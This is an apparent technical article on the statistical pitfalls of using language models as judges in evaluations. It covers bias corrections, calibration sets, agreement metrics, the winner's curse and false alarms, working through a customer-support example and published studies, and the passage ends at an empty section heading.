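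The correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates on the voting site Chatbot Arena and estimated the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw grades reproduced the human ranking in 86 of 100 random splits of the data, but the corrected grades did so in only 46, because the noise in the estimated error rates outweighed the bias the correction removed. The correction helped Gemini 3 Flash, whose raw grades never reproduced the human ranking and whose corrected grades did so in 37 splits. When human labels covered 40% of the data instead of 10%, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising its success from 61 splits to 75.

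The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set as on the test responses. If the error rates depend on something measurable, such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long responses separately and then averaging the results. Each group then needs enough human labels. For a scale with more than two grades, the correction uses the probability of every judge grade given every human grade, so a five-point scale has 20 error rates to estimate instead of two.

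### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a judge's average is to measure how far it is from the human average on a sample, then subtract that gap. This method, called prediction-powered inference, needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity and works directly with numerical grades. Suppose the judge's average over 2,000 replies is 4.10 out of 5. On 100 other replies from the same prompt, chosen at random, the judge's average is 4.15 and the human average is 3.95. The judge's average is 0.20 too high on this sample, so the corrected average for the 2,000 replies is 4.10 − 0.20 = 3.90.

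A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on labelled replies + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled replies − judge's average on labelled replies)

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary method, and at λ = 0 it does not use the judge's scores. PPI++ picks the weight that makes the estimate least variable, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero and does little harm. A poor judge does more harm in the Rogan–Gladen formula, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error.

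In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, for pass-or-fail grades and large samples, even ordinary prediction-powered inference gives estimates that vary less than Rogan–Gladen's unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that, under the same conditions, no standard method gives estimates that vary less than those of PPI++ with the best weight. The table applies their formulas to the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, in a case where 90% of the system's replies are good, people label 200 of them at random, and the judge grades an unlimited number.

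| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 points |

Only PPI++ is more precise than using the 200 human labels and discarding the judge.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes on 10% of the comparisons as the calibration set. PPI++ gave the narrowest 90% intervals, at 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the ordinary method and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the calibration sets had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula for a proportion, those votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added almost no precision, which fits their low J of 0.14 to 0.46.

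Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wider intervals, because it still works when the share of good replies differs between the calibration set and the test set. Suppose 75% of the calibration replies are good but only 50% of the new ones are. Our judge passes 75% of the calibration replies, the same as the true share, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction and leaves the new score at 60%, while Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 50%.

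This advantage matters if a team reuses old labels. If the team instead labels a random sample of the responses it wants to score, the two shares will differ only by chance, and PPI++ is the better choice. Any change in the judge's error rates since the last version then doesn't matter either.

### One calibration set for two systems

A team that has labelled the old prompt's replies may want to use the same error rates to correct the new prompt's score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined this use of a shared calibration set for two systems. The corrected difference between their scores is the raw difference divided by J, so the correction can never change which system is ahead. If the judge's error rates differ between the systems and this distorts the raw difference by δ, the corrected difference is wrong by δ/J. With a J of 0.4, a 4-point distortion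 becomes a 10-point error.

Fiedler tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge decided from their reasoning whether each answer was correct. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The shared calibration set had labels only for Qwen's answers.

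| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw grades put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction nearly tripled its false lead. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, mostly because the judge rejected many of Gemma's correct answers. With another judge, Gemma 4 31B, the shared correction gave a difference of −21.8 points. With separate labels for each model, Rogan–Gladen no longer gave a confident wrong result, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ used no more labels than the shared correction and put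 the right model ahead, but it overestimated the lead and its interval did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This check clearly detected a difference in biology. In mathematics the interval included zero, so the check did not detect a difference, yet the shared correction still turned a near-tie into a clear win for Qwen. A team can therefore use the check to reject a shared calibration set but not to approve one.

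The same problem appeared in Li's study of coding agents. Using the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. A team comparing two prompts should label some replies from both.

### How many human labels a judge can save

When a team has to collect human labels anyway, a judge helps by reducing how many it needs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve that number, no matter how many responses the judge grades.

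The proof covers pass-or-fail grades, human labels for a random sample, and estimates that are correct on average. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with the human labels on at least 50% of responses, but on no larger a share than the system gets right. Under these conditions, the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels, ρ², is at most 0.5. The judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most:

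1 / (1 − ρ²)

The support judge meets the condition when 90% of the replies are good. It agrees with people on 88% of the replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7), slightly below the 90% that the system gets right. It misjudges 12% of the replies, more than the 10% that are bad, so its verdicts give limited information about how many are bad. Here ρ² is about 0.24, and 200 human labels combined with the judge give about as precise an estimate as 264 human labels alone.

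Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest savings on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts saved more labels, but the factor still stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the system it graded.

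This limit still applies to newer judges, because it depends on how the judge compares with the system, and systems improve too. The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. For example, it rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system. Judging may be easier for many support replies, since noticing a missing delivery date can be easier than writing a good reply.

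Judges save even less labeling when the team compares two versions. Li found that on a set of web-agent tasks with expert labels, judges multiplied the value of a label by 1.64 on average when estimating one agent's success rate, but by only 1.30 when estimating the difference between two agents. Two agents usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so there are fewer differences for the judge to detect.

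With the Rogan–Gladen correction, adding a judge can give a less precise estimate than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected grades can be more precise than the same number of human labels. When both are 90%, the corrected grades are more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of response pairs.

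These labels are needed even when a judge has high agreement with people. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge with 85% agreement can be off by 15 points in either direction if all its mistakes go the same way. The error could be +15 points for one system and −15 for another, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only for systems more than 30 points apart.

### What counts as true

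Each of these methods corrects the judge towards the human labels, so the result depends on how the team chose those labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that the team has a fixed rule for settling disagreements. For subjective qualities, the choice of rule can change the "true" rate more than the judge's errors do.

Suppose every rater would pass 120 of the 200 support replies, and 60% of raters would pass each of the other 80. If a reply counts as good when most raters pass it, the true pass rate is 100%. If the team instead wants the average share of raters who would pass a reply, the true rate is (120 + 0.6 × 80) / 200, or 84%. A judge that passes 84% of the replies is therefore 16 points too low by the first definition and correct by the second. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the definition, so a team can't use error rates based on majority verdicts to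 estimate a pass rate based on individual raters.

A majority verdict also hides the replies for which, as Guerdan and colleagues argue, more than one grade is reasonable. Using one rater per reply doesn't solve this, because the correction then counts any disagreement with that rater as the judge's error, even when it comes from the rater's own slip or personal taste. Even on the web-agent tasks, where success is less subjective than tone, two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the cases they both labelled.

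Sometimes the judge and the reference measure different things. Li compared two customer-service agents on tasks where software checked whether the database ended up in the right state. One agent led by nine points on that check, but one judge reversed the order by penalising a procedural habit that the check didn't cover. If the team cares only about the final outcome, the reversal is an error that human labels or database checks can correct. If the procedure matters to customers or under company policy, correcting the judge towards the database check would remove information the team needs.

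## False confidence

The support team's evidence for shipping its new prompt could all be true even if the prompt is no better than the old one. The new prompt averages 4.10 out of 5 and the old one 4.00. The team argues that the judge agrees with people 85% of the time and gives the same grades when rerun, and that the error bar on the gain excludes zero. The new prompt also scored best of the ten the team tried.

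### Agreement with people

The highest agreement any judge reached on MT-Bench in spring 2026 was about 85%. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 2,981 from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench. JudgeBench's labels depend on which response is objectively correct. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench |
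|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to balanced labels, meaning that people chose the first response, the second response or a tie about equally often. But balanced labels lower chance agreement, which would narrow the gap. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78.

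Ties are a better explanation for the gap, because the raw figure leaves them out and kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement over all pairs, close to the 66% GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties counted. The gap is much smaller on RewardBench, which has no ties. GPT-4.1-mini matched 89.9% of the benchmark's labels and had a kappa of 0.795, about what the correction for chance alone would produce.

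The 85% therefore covers only pairs where people had a preference. Two versions of a support prompt will often produce replies that people consider equally good. Suppose people would call 120 of the 200 pairs ties, but the judge is biased toward the new prompt's phrasing and picks the new reply in 80 of them and the old one in 40. The new prompt gains a lead of 40 wins from pairs that people would call ties, and the judge's 85% agreement stays the same.

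Agreement on one kind of material may not carry over to another either. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came twentieth on JudgeBench, where it matched only 66.4% of the labels. MiniMax M2.7 came seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench ranks mean little, though, because all 21 kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. The benchmarks also differ in purpose, since MT-Bench tests whether a judge shares people's preferences and JudgeBench tests whether it recognises a correct answer. A published agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge support replies.

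### The same grades on a rerun

Norman and colleagues also measured repeatability for 17 of the judges. Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs, yet it chose the response in the same position in 69.2% of its comparisons. Swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and chose the response in the same position 62.5% of the time.

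High repeatability is weak evidence for or against a judge's validity. Norman and colleagues write that the most reproducible judges are among the least valid, and Qwen3 8B fits that pattern, with the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the third most repeatable judge on MT-Bench and had the highest or second-highest kappa on every set. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable of the 17 and still came fifth on JudgeBench.

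Length was a much smaller problem than order in the same study. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists they contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. The newer result comes from one rubric for direct comparisons, so judges that grade answers separately may still favour long ones.

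A judge can give repeatable grades that are far from people's views, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows. GPT-2, a very small and old model, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine people graded each response from 0 to 100, and two small judges running on local hardware each graded it three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
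| Correlation with people's average grade | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Correlation on writing questions only | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Average distance from people's grade | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was further from people's grades. Human disagreement can't explain the difference, because the nine people's grades had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is unusually high for ratings of this kind. The overrating fits the earlier finding that judges tend to grade weak systems too highly, and a stronger judge grading better responses would probably be less far off.

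The two judges' grades correlated at 0.53 with each other, more strongly than either judge's did with people's grades. Their agreement would have somewhat reassured a team that added the second judge to check the first, although both judges graded much too high.

Repeating a grading request sometimes returns a stored response instead of a new grade. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that the service passing requests to the models at first returned exact copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeated gradings, which made the judges seem perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the problem only because the study had logged an identifier for each response.

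Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Zheng and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-4's instructions, and the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They left the examples out of their standard prompt because of the cost and because they couldn't tell whether the examples introduced new biases.

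### What the error bar leaves out

Teams usually compute an error bar from the spread of grades in a single run. That spread already includes the judge's independent noise, so they don't need to add it separately.

Shared error doesn't widen the spread, because it moves all the grades in a run together. Suppose the two prompts are equally good, but a judge update between gradings raises the new replies' grades by 0.10 points, as in the earlier example. If the difference between the new and old grades on a question has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the team can expect the following results.

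| Questions | Measured gain | 95% interval | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0 |

Grading more questions makes the team more certain of a gain that doesn't exist. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about judges whose error rates differ between two versions. An A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of real users, has the same problem if the judge scores the conversations.

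Design choices that apply to a whole run can greatly change a judge's leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models classify 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Design choices rarely changed the judges' accuracy much, but detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models lowered it by as much as 56.1. They still consider judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate, but a confidence interval from one design does not show how lenient another would have been.

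Regrading the old replies removes the effect of a judge update but not a judge's bias toward a particular system, because the same bias will affect the new grades. Anand measured this bias with nine judges, who graded responses from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) on a scale from 0 to 5. Allowing for disagreement between judges, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points over 30 MT-Bench questions before one judge could reliably separate them. With 80 questions the threshold was 0.54, and these two figures imply that even an unlimited number of questions would lower it only to about 0.48.

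Anand then collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench. The median improvement was 0.17 points on the same scale, and all 17 were below the threshold. The improvements may be real, but a different judge might not have found them.

The threshold is also probably too strict for the support team. Anand's nine judges included one chosen because it was weak, one outdated model and a second copy of another judge. Anand measures reliability as the share of variation in system scores that reflects differences the judges agree on. Dropping those three judges raised the reliability of one judge with unlimited questions from 0.60 to 0.80 on MT-Bench, and from 0.79 to 0.92 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions from real users. Two versions of one support prompt also run on the same model and probably produce answers in a similar style, so a judge's preferences should affect them more equally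 than they affect unrelated systems.

Direct comparisons reduced this error much further. When four judges compared a group of systems with a fixed baseline in both orders, the same measure reached 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, which is larger than the median gain of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. If the team always put the new reply first, the new prompt's win rate would be about 4 points higher than with a balanced order. A swap test would reveal this, but only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit reported controlling the order.

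### The best of ten prompts

Suppose the team tested ten prompts on 100 questions each, and all ten have a true pass rate of 70%. Their measured pass rates will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The team should therefore expect its top prompt to score about 77%, which is 7 points above its true pass rate, an overestimate that statisticians call the winner's curse.

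| Equally good prompts tested | Expected inflation, 100 questions each | Expected inflation, 400 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 5.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 10.3 points | 5.2 points |

Testing all the prompts on the same questions reduces the inflation, because an unusually hard set lowers every score. If the prompts' results on a question have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation for ten prompts falls from 7 points to 5.

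The winning prompt's error bar doesn't account for the nine prompts that lost. If a prompt's true rate is 70%, its 95% interval has about a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above 70%. With ten such prompts, all independent, the chance that at least one interval does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

Picking the version with the highest score tends to overstate how good it is, even when the grading is perfect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied models that improve their own instructions on classification and arithmetic tasks with known answers. In each round, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The study measured inflation as the gap between the best version's score on the questions used for selection and its accuracy on other questions. The inflation was about as large as a simple noise model predicts, over nine settings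 and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. A judge's random errors would add to it.

The team can remove the inflation by testing the winning prompt on new questions. The prompt won partly because the first 100 questions happened to suit it and partly because the judge's random errors favoured it. Neither advantage carries over to new questions, so its expected score on them is 70%. Regrading the original replies is not enough, because it changes the judge's random errors but not the questions.

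Testing on fresh questions doesn't remove a judge's bias, however. If the judge favours long replies, a search through ten prompts will tend to select one that produces long replies, and that prompt will score just as well on the next 100 questions. To detect the bias, the team needs people to grade some of the fresh replies.

If fresh questions are scarce, a statistical correction can partly help. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested one for leaderboards. The correction reduced the winner's inflated score, but models only half a percentage point apart remained hard to rank.

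### Grades crowded at the top

An average grade of 8 out of 10 can give a team false confidence in its responses if the judge grades poor ones almost as high. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) tested 12 judges on pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, grading each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained for judging, gave even the worse responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. Repeated grades of the same response also varied, and even the steadiest judges gave their most common grade only 70% to 80% of the time.

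When most grades are high, the two responses in many pairs get the same grade. The table shows how three of the judges graded pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one response.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Same grade | Other response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1 to 5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
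| Qwen2.5 70B | 1 to 10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A wider scale helped Llama, since it put most of the pairs it no longer tied in the right order. InternLM's ties also fell by half, but it ordered the newly separated pairs wrongly as often as correctly, so the finer grades only made it look more discriminating. GPT-4 is an imperfect reference, and people might also have called some of these pairs ties.

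When a judge crowds its grades together, a team that ships any change that doesn't lower the average can ship one that makes replies worse. Suppose 100 replies deserve a 5 and 100 deserve a 4, but the judge gives them all a 5. If a new prompt makes 50 of the best replies slightly worse, so that they deserve a 4, the true average falls from 4.50 to 4.25 while the judge's average stays at 5.00. The error bar on the judge's average has zero width because the grades are all identical.

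Girrbach and colleagues tried three ways to get finer grades from information inside the judge. First, they used the probability-weighted average that Wang and colleagues also tested. Second, they asked the judge whether the response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the grade. Third, they trained a small classifier on the judge's internal activations, the numbers the judge computes while reading the response.

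Over ten sets of response pairs, using the weighted average instead of ordinary grades from 1 to 10 (with ties broken at random) raised accuracy from 74% to 80% for Phi-4 and from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. It lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 74% to 64%, although the other two methods both raised it to 78%. Prometheus, another model trained for judging, didn't follow the instructions for the first two methods and gave no usable grades. A team therefore has to check that the method works with its own judge.

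Girrbach and colleagues add that these finer grades can be shifted and stretched freely, which they say solves the crowding. Stretching makes differences easier to see, but the team still has to compare the grades with human ones to learn which replies are good enough to send to customers.

### Rankings that look certain

A rubric with several criteria can make evidence look stronger than it is, because the judge may base every grade on one general impression. If a judge's grades for the warmth, accuracy, completeness, brevity and style of support replies all rise, the team may mistake a better general impression for five separate improvements.

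Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (*When Judgment Becomes Noise*, 2025) looked for this pattern in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks models by their responses to 500 difficult questions. Four judges compared each response with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues used regression to measure how well the five grades predicted the verdict, allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria.

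| Judge | Share of variation in the verdict that the five grades don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

The criteria were also hard to tell apart, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Yet when Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, as the benchmark does, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They conclude that the conversion hides the uncertainty, and that a ranking can look very certain even when it is mostly noise.

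Some of the unexplained variation may come from how it was measured rather than from judges departing from the rubric. The judge was told to consider how much each criterion should count for the type of question. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry would be following the rubric, but a regression with fixed weights would leave part of its verdicts unexplained. Feuer and colleagues also recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract an answer, which adds variation unrelated to the criteria. These causes might account for much of GPT-4o-mini's 26%, but probably not for DeepSeek's 90%.

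The near-perfect fit after conversion is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. A rating combines verdicts on hundreds of questions, so independent noise largely cancels. Good models also tend to be better on every criterion, so the criteria produce similar rankings even if the judge can distinguish them in a single response. However, errors shared across verdicts don't cancel, and a smooth ranking doesn't reveal them.

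Anand found a reliability of up to 0.92 on Arena-Hard questions, which means that current judges largely agree on which systems are better. This conflicts with the view that rankings by AI judges are mostly noise. Feuer and colleagues used older judges, so their figures may overstate the problem today. But judges can agree without following the rubric, and their agreement is less useful when systems are close. Among ten leading models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in grades on three of Anand's four question sets. *MÖVE* recommends reading its own ranking as broad tiers for a similar reason.

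Feuer and colleagues also combine several statistics into an index of how well a benchmark fits its rubric. One is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently different questions separate good responses from bad ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that such a coefficient should not be read as a measure of the judge's ability, because it depends partly on how much the responses differ in quality.

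The support team can test whether its judge grades each criterion separately. It could have the judge grade a warm, complete reply, then change only the delivery date to a wrong one and have the judge grade it again. If the warmth grade falls along with the accuracy grade, a rise on all five criteria is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

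## Unnecessary pessimism

A team that has learned to doubt its judge's good results may still accept bad ones too easily. Suppose the support team ships its new prompt, and the judge flags hundreds of live replies as bad. The average grade drops after the provider updates the judge, and an audit finds a kappa of only 0.25 between the judge and human labels. The team might conclude that the system is failing, that a recent change made the replies worse, or that the judge is useless. Each conclusion could be wrong for a different reason.

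### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose 50 of 10,000 support replies are bad, or 0.5%. The judge flags 95% of the bad replies and passes 98% of the good ones. In the terms used so far, its specificity is 95% and its sensitivity is 98%, though studies that treat a failure as the thing to detect swap the two names. The judge flags about 48 bad replies and 2% of the 9,950 good ones, which is 199, so only 48 of its 247 flags are correct. A team that counted every flag as a bad reply would estimate a failure rate of 2.5%, five times the true figure.

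The share of flags that are correct is called precision. The table shows how it changes for the same judge when failures become rarer.

| Share of replies that are bad | Bad replies flagged | Good replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 160 | 92% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 199 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. As the product improves, real failures become rarer but the judge keeps raising false alarms, so nearly all of its flags on a very good product are wrong.

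Grading the flagged replies again helps if the false alarms are random. A second grading would then clear all but about 4 of the 199 good replies that were flagged, and still fail about 45 of the 48 bad ones. If the judge misreads the same good replies every time, a second grading clears none of them.

### MagicSchool's 21 judges

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools used by millions of teachers. Each of the company's 21 AI judges looks for one kind of failure, such as harmful content, unearned praise or a response that breaks off. Analysts review the flagged responses and decide whether the product needs to change. Over six months, the judges failed 140,000 responses in 2.5 million gradings. A second AI judge re-examined those failures and confirmed only 6% of them.

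For 16 of the judges, the company now counts a response as a failure only if the same model fails it in every one of three to five gradings. Grading stops as soon as the response passes, so most responses still need only one grading. The company also chose the model separately for each judge and softened most of the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures count. The old rubric for unearned praise could fail a response for three phrases of praise close together, so warm feedback failed even when it also contained specific corrections. Under the new rubric, a response fails only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching.

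On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88 and the real failures among them rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The judge that looks for shallow answers went from flagging 54.71% of the cases to flagging 0.12%.

Repeated grading probably accounts for the smaller part of this. In an early trial with unchanged rubrics, Rohlfs and colleagues required three failing grades instead of one for three of the judges, and flags fell by about 40%. If the false alarms had been independent noise, nearly all of them would have disappeared. Most of the flags must have come from responses that the judges failed repeatedly. This fits the company's impression that the rubric changes helped most, though it did not test the three remedies separately.

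To check that the judges still caught serious failures, the team assembled 570 synthetic responses with obvious, severe faults, and people reviewed each one. All 21 judges caught every case meant for them, whereas the weakest had caught 73.3% before the changes. The team rejected one candidate rubric because it passed a response that ignored a student's signs of distress. Some of these test sets are small, so a judge that catches 12 out of 12 failures could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

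MagicSchool is assessing its own system, and it tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the improvement. Reviewers checked the last 88 flags by hand but used fixed rules for some of the first 4,002, so they may have missed real failures in the first audit. Missed failures can't explain most of the gain, because even if reviewers missed three quarters of the real failures, the initial precision would have been only 2.4%.

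More seriously, requiring unanimous "fail" votes can hide borderline failures. If a judge fails a response 99% of the time, five independent gradings will all fail it 95% of the time. If the judge fails it 70% of the time, all five will fail it only 17% of the time. The team left borderline cases out of its severe test set, so the tests can't reveal this loss. MagicSchool records split votes in a separate, lower-priority list, and Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be unsuitable for a system that blocks harmful content as it appears.

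### A stricter judge

A provider upgraded one of MagicSchool's judge models, which cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. A drop that large is suspicious in itself, but the company still had to take time to confirm that its product had not changed. A team could more easily mistake a smaller shift for a real decline.

*ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, had two judges grade the same 9,874 checklist items. Qwen3.8 Flash passed 88.0% of them and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 82.1%. Switching from the Qwen judge to the DeepSeek one would lower the overall score by 5.9 points even though the agents' work was identical. The two judges still ranked the agents in almost the same order. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, compared six judges and found the same pattern. The stricter judges gave lower scores but preserved the order of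 the systems.

Stricter instructions can have this effect even when the model stays the same. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told a Gemini judge to choose the lower grade when it was torn between two. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's average grades for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23, depending on the quality being graded. For an assistant's responses, four of the five average grades fell by 0.04 to 0.15, and the fifth rose slightly. A fall of 0.15 corresponds to 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, six times the gain the support team was trying to detect.

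The team can detect such a shift by regrading a small number of old responses, as it can with a reworded rubric. If it regraded 200 items under the stricter of the two *ARE-bench* judges, it could expect the pass rate to fall by 5.9 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 10, assuming the items are independent.

Regrading old conversations doesn't reveal a judge's bias against a new system. In Li's study, GPT-6 Sol was the judge that reversed the order of two customer-service agents. It scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.8 points below GPT-4o on online-shop tasks, partly because Claude often called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade. GPT-4o did this far less often. A company that had switched from GPT-4o to Claude could have regraded GPT-4o's old conversations, found that the grades hadn't changed, and wrongly concluded that Claude was solving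 fewer customer problems. Reading some of Claude's failed conversations would have revealed the cause.

### "No significant difference"

A team may also drop a good change because the judge's grades show no statistically significant improvement. With 200 replies per prompt, the judge from the earlier example (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) would miss a true 10-point improvement about two thirds of the time.

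Suppose this judge passes 78% of the old prompt's replies and 81% of the new prompt's, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +11 points. The judge shrinks true differences to 0.6 of their size, so if it treats both prompts alike, the interval for the true difference runs from about −8 to +18 points. That is compatible with either a large improvement or a substantial decline. The result would be evidence against a useful improvement only if the whole interval lay below the smallest gain the team cares about.

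In Li's study, missed improvements were common when judges graded web agents. The judges' conclusions differed from those based on expert labels in 29 of 90 comparisons, and in 27 of those 29, the expert labels showed a significant difference that the judge's grades did not. For coding agents, most disagreements went the other way. In 8 of 11, the judges reported an improvement that the software tests could not confirm. A noisy judge is therefore not always too cautious, particularly when its mistakes favour the newer system.

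Some of the noise in grades comes from the system being graded, which may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many tests and found that this variation usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging the grades of several answers to each question can therefore make a real improvement much easier to detect.

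### Low kappa and rare failures

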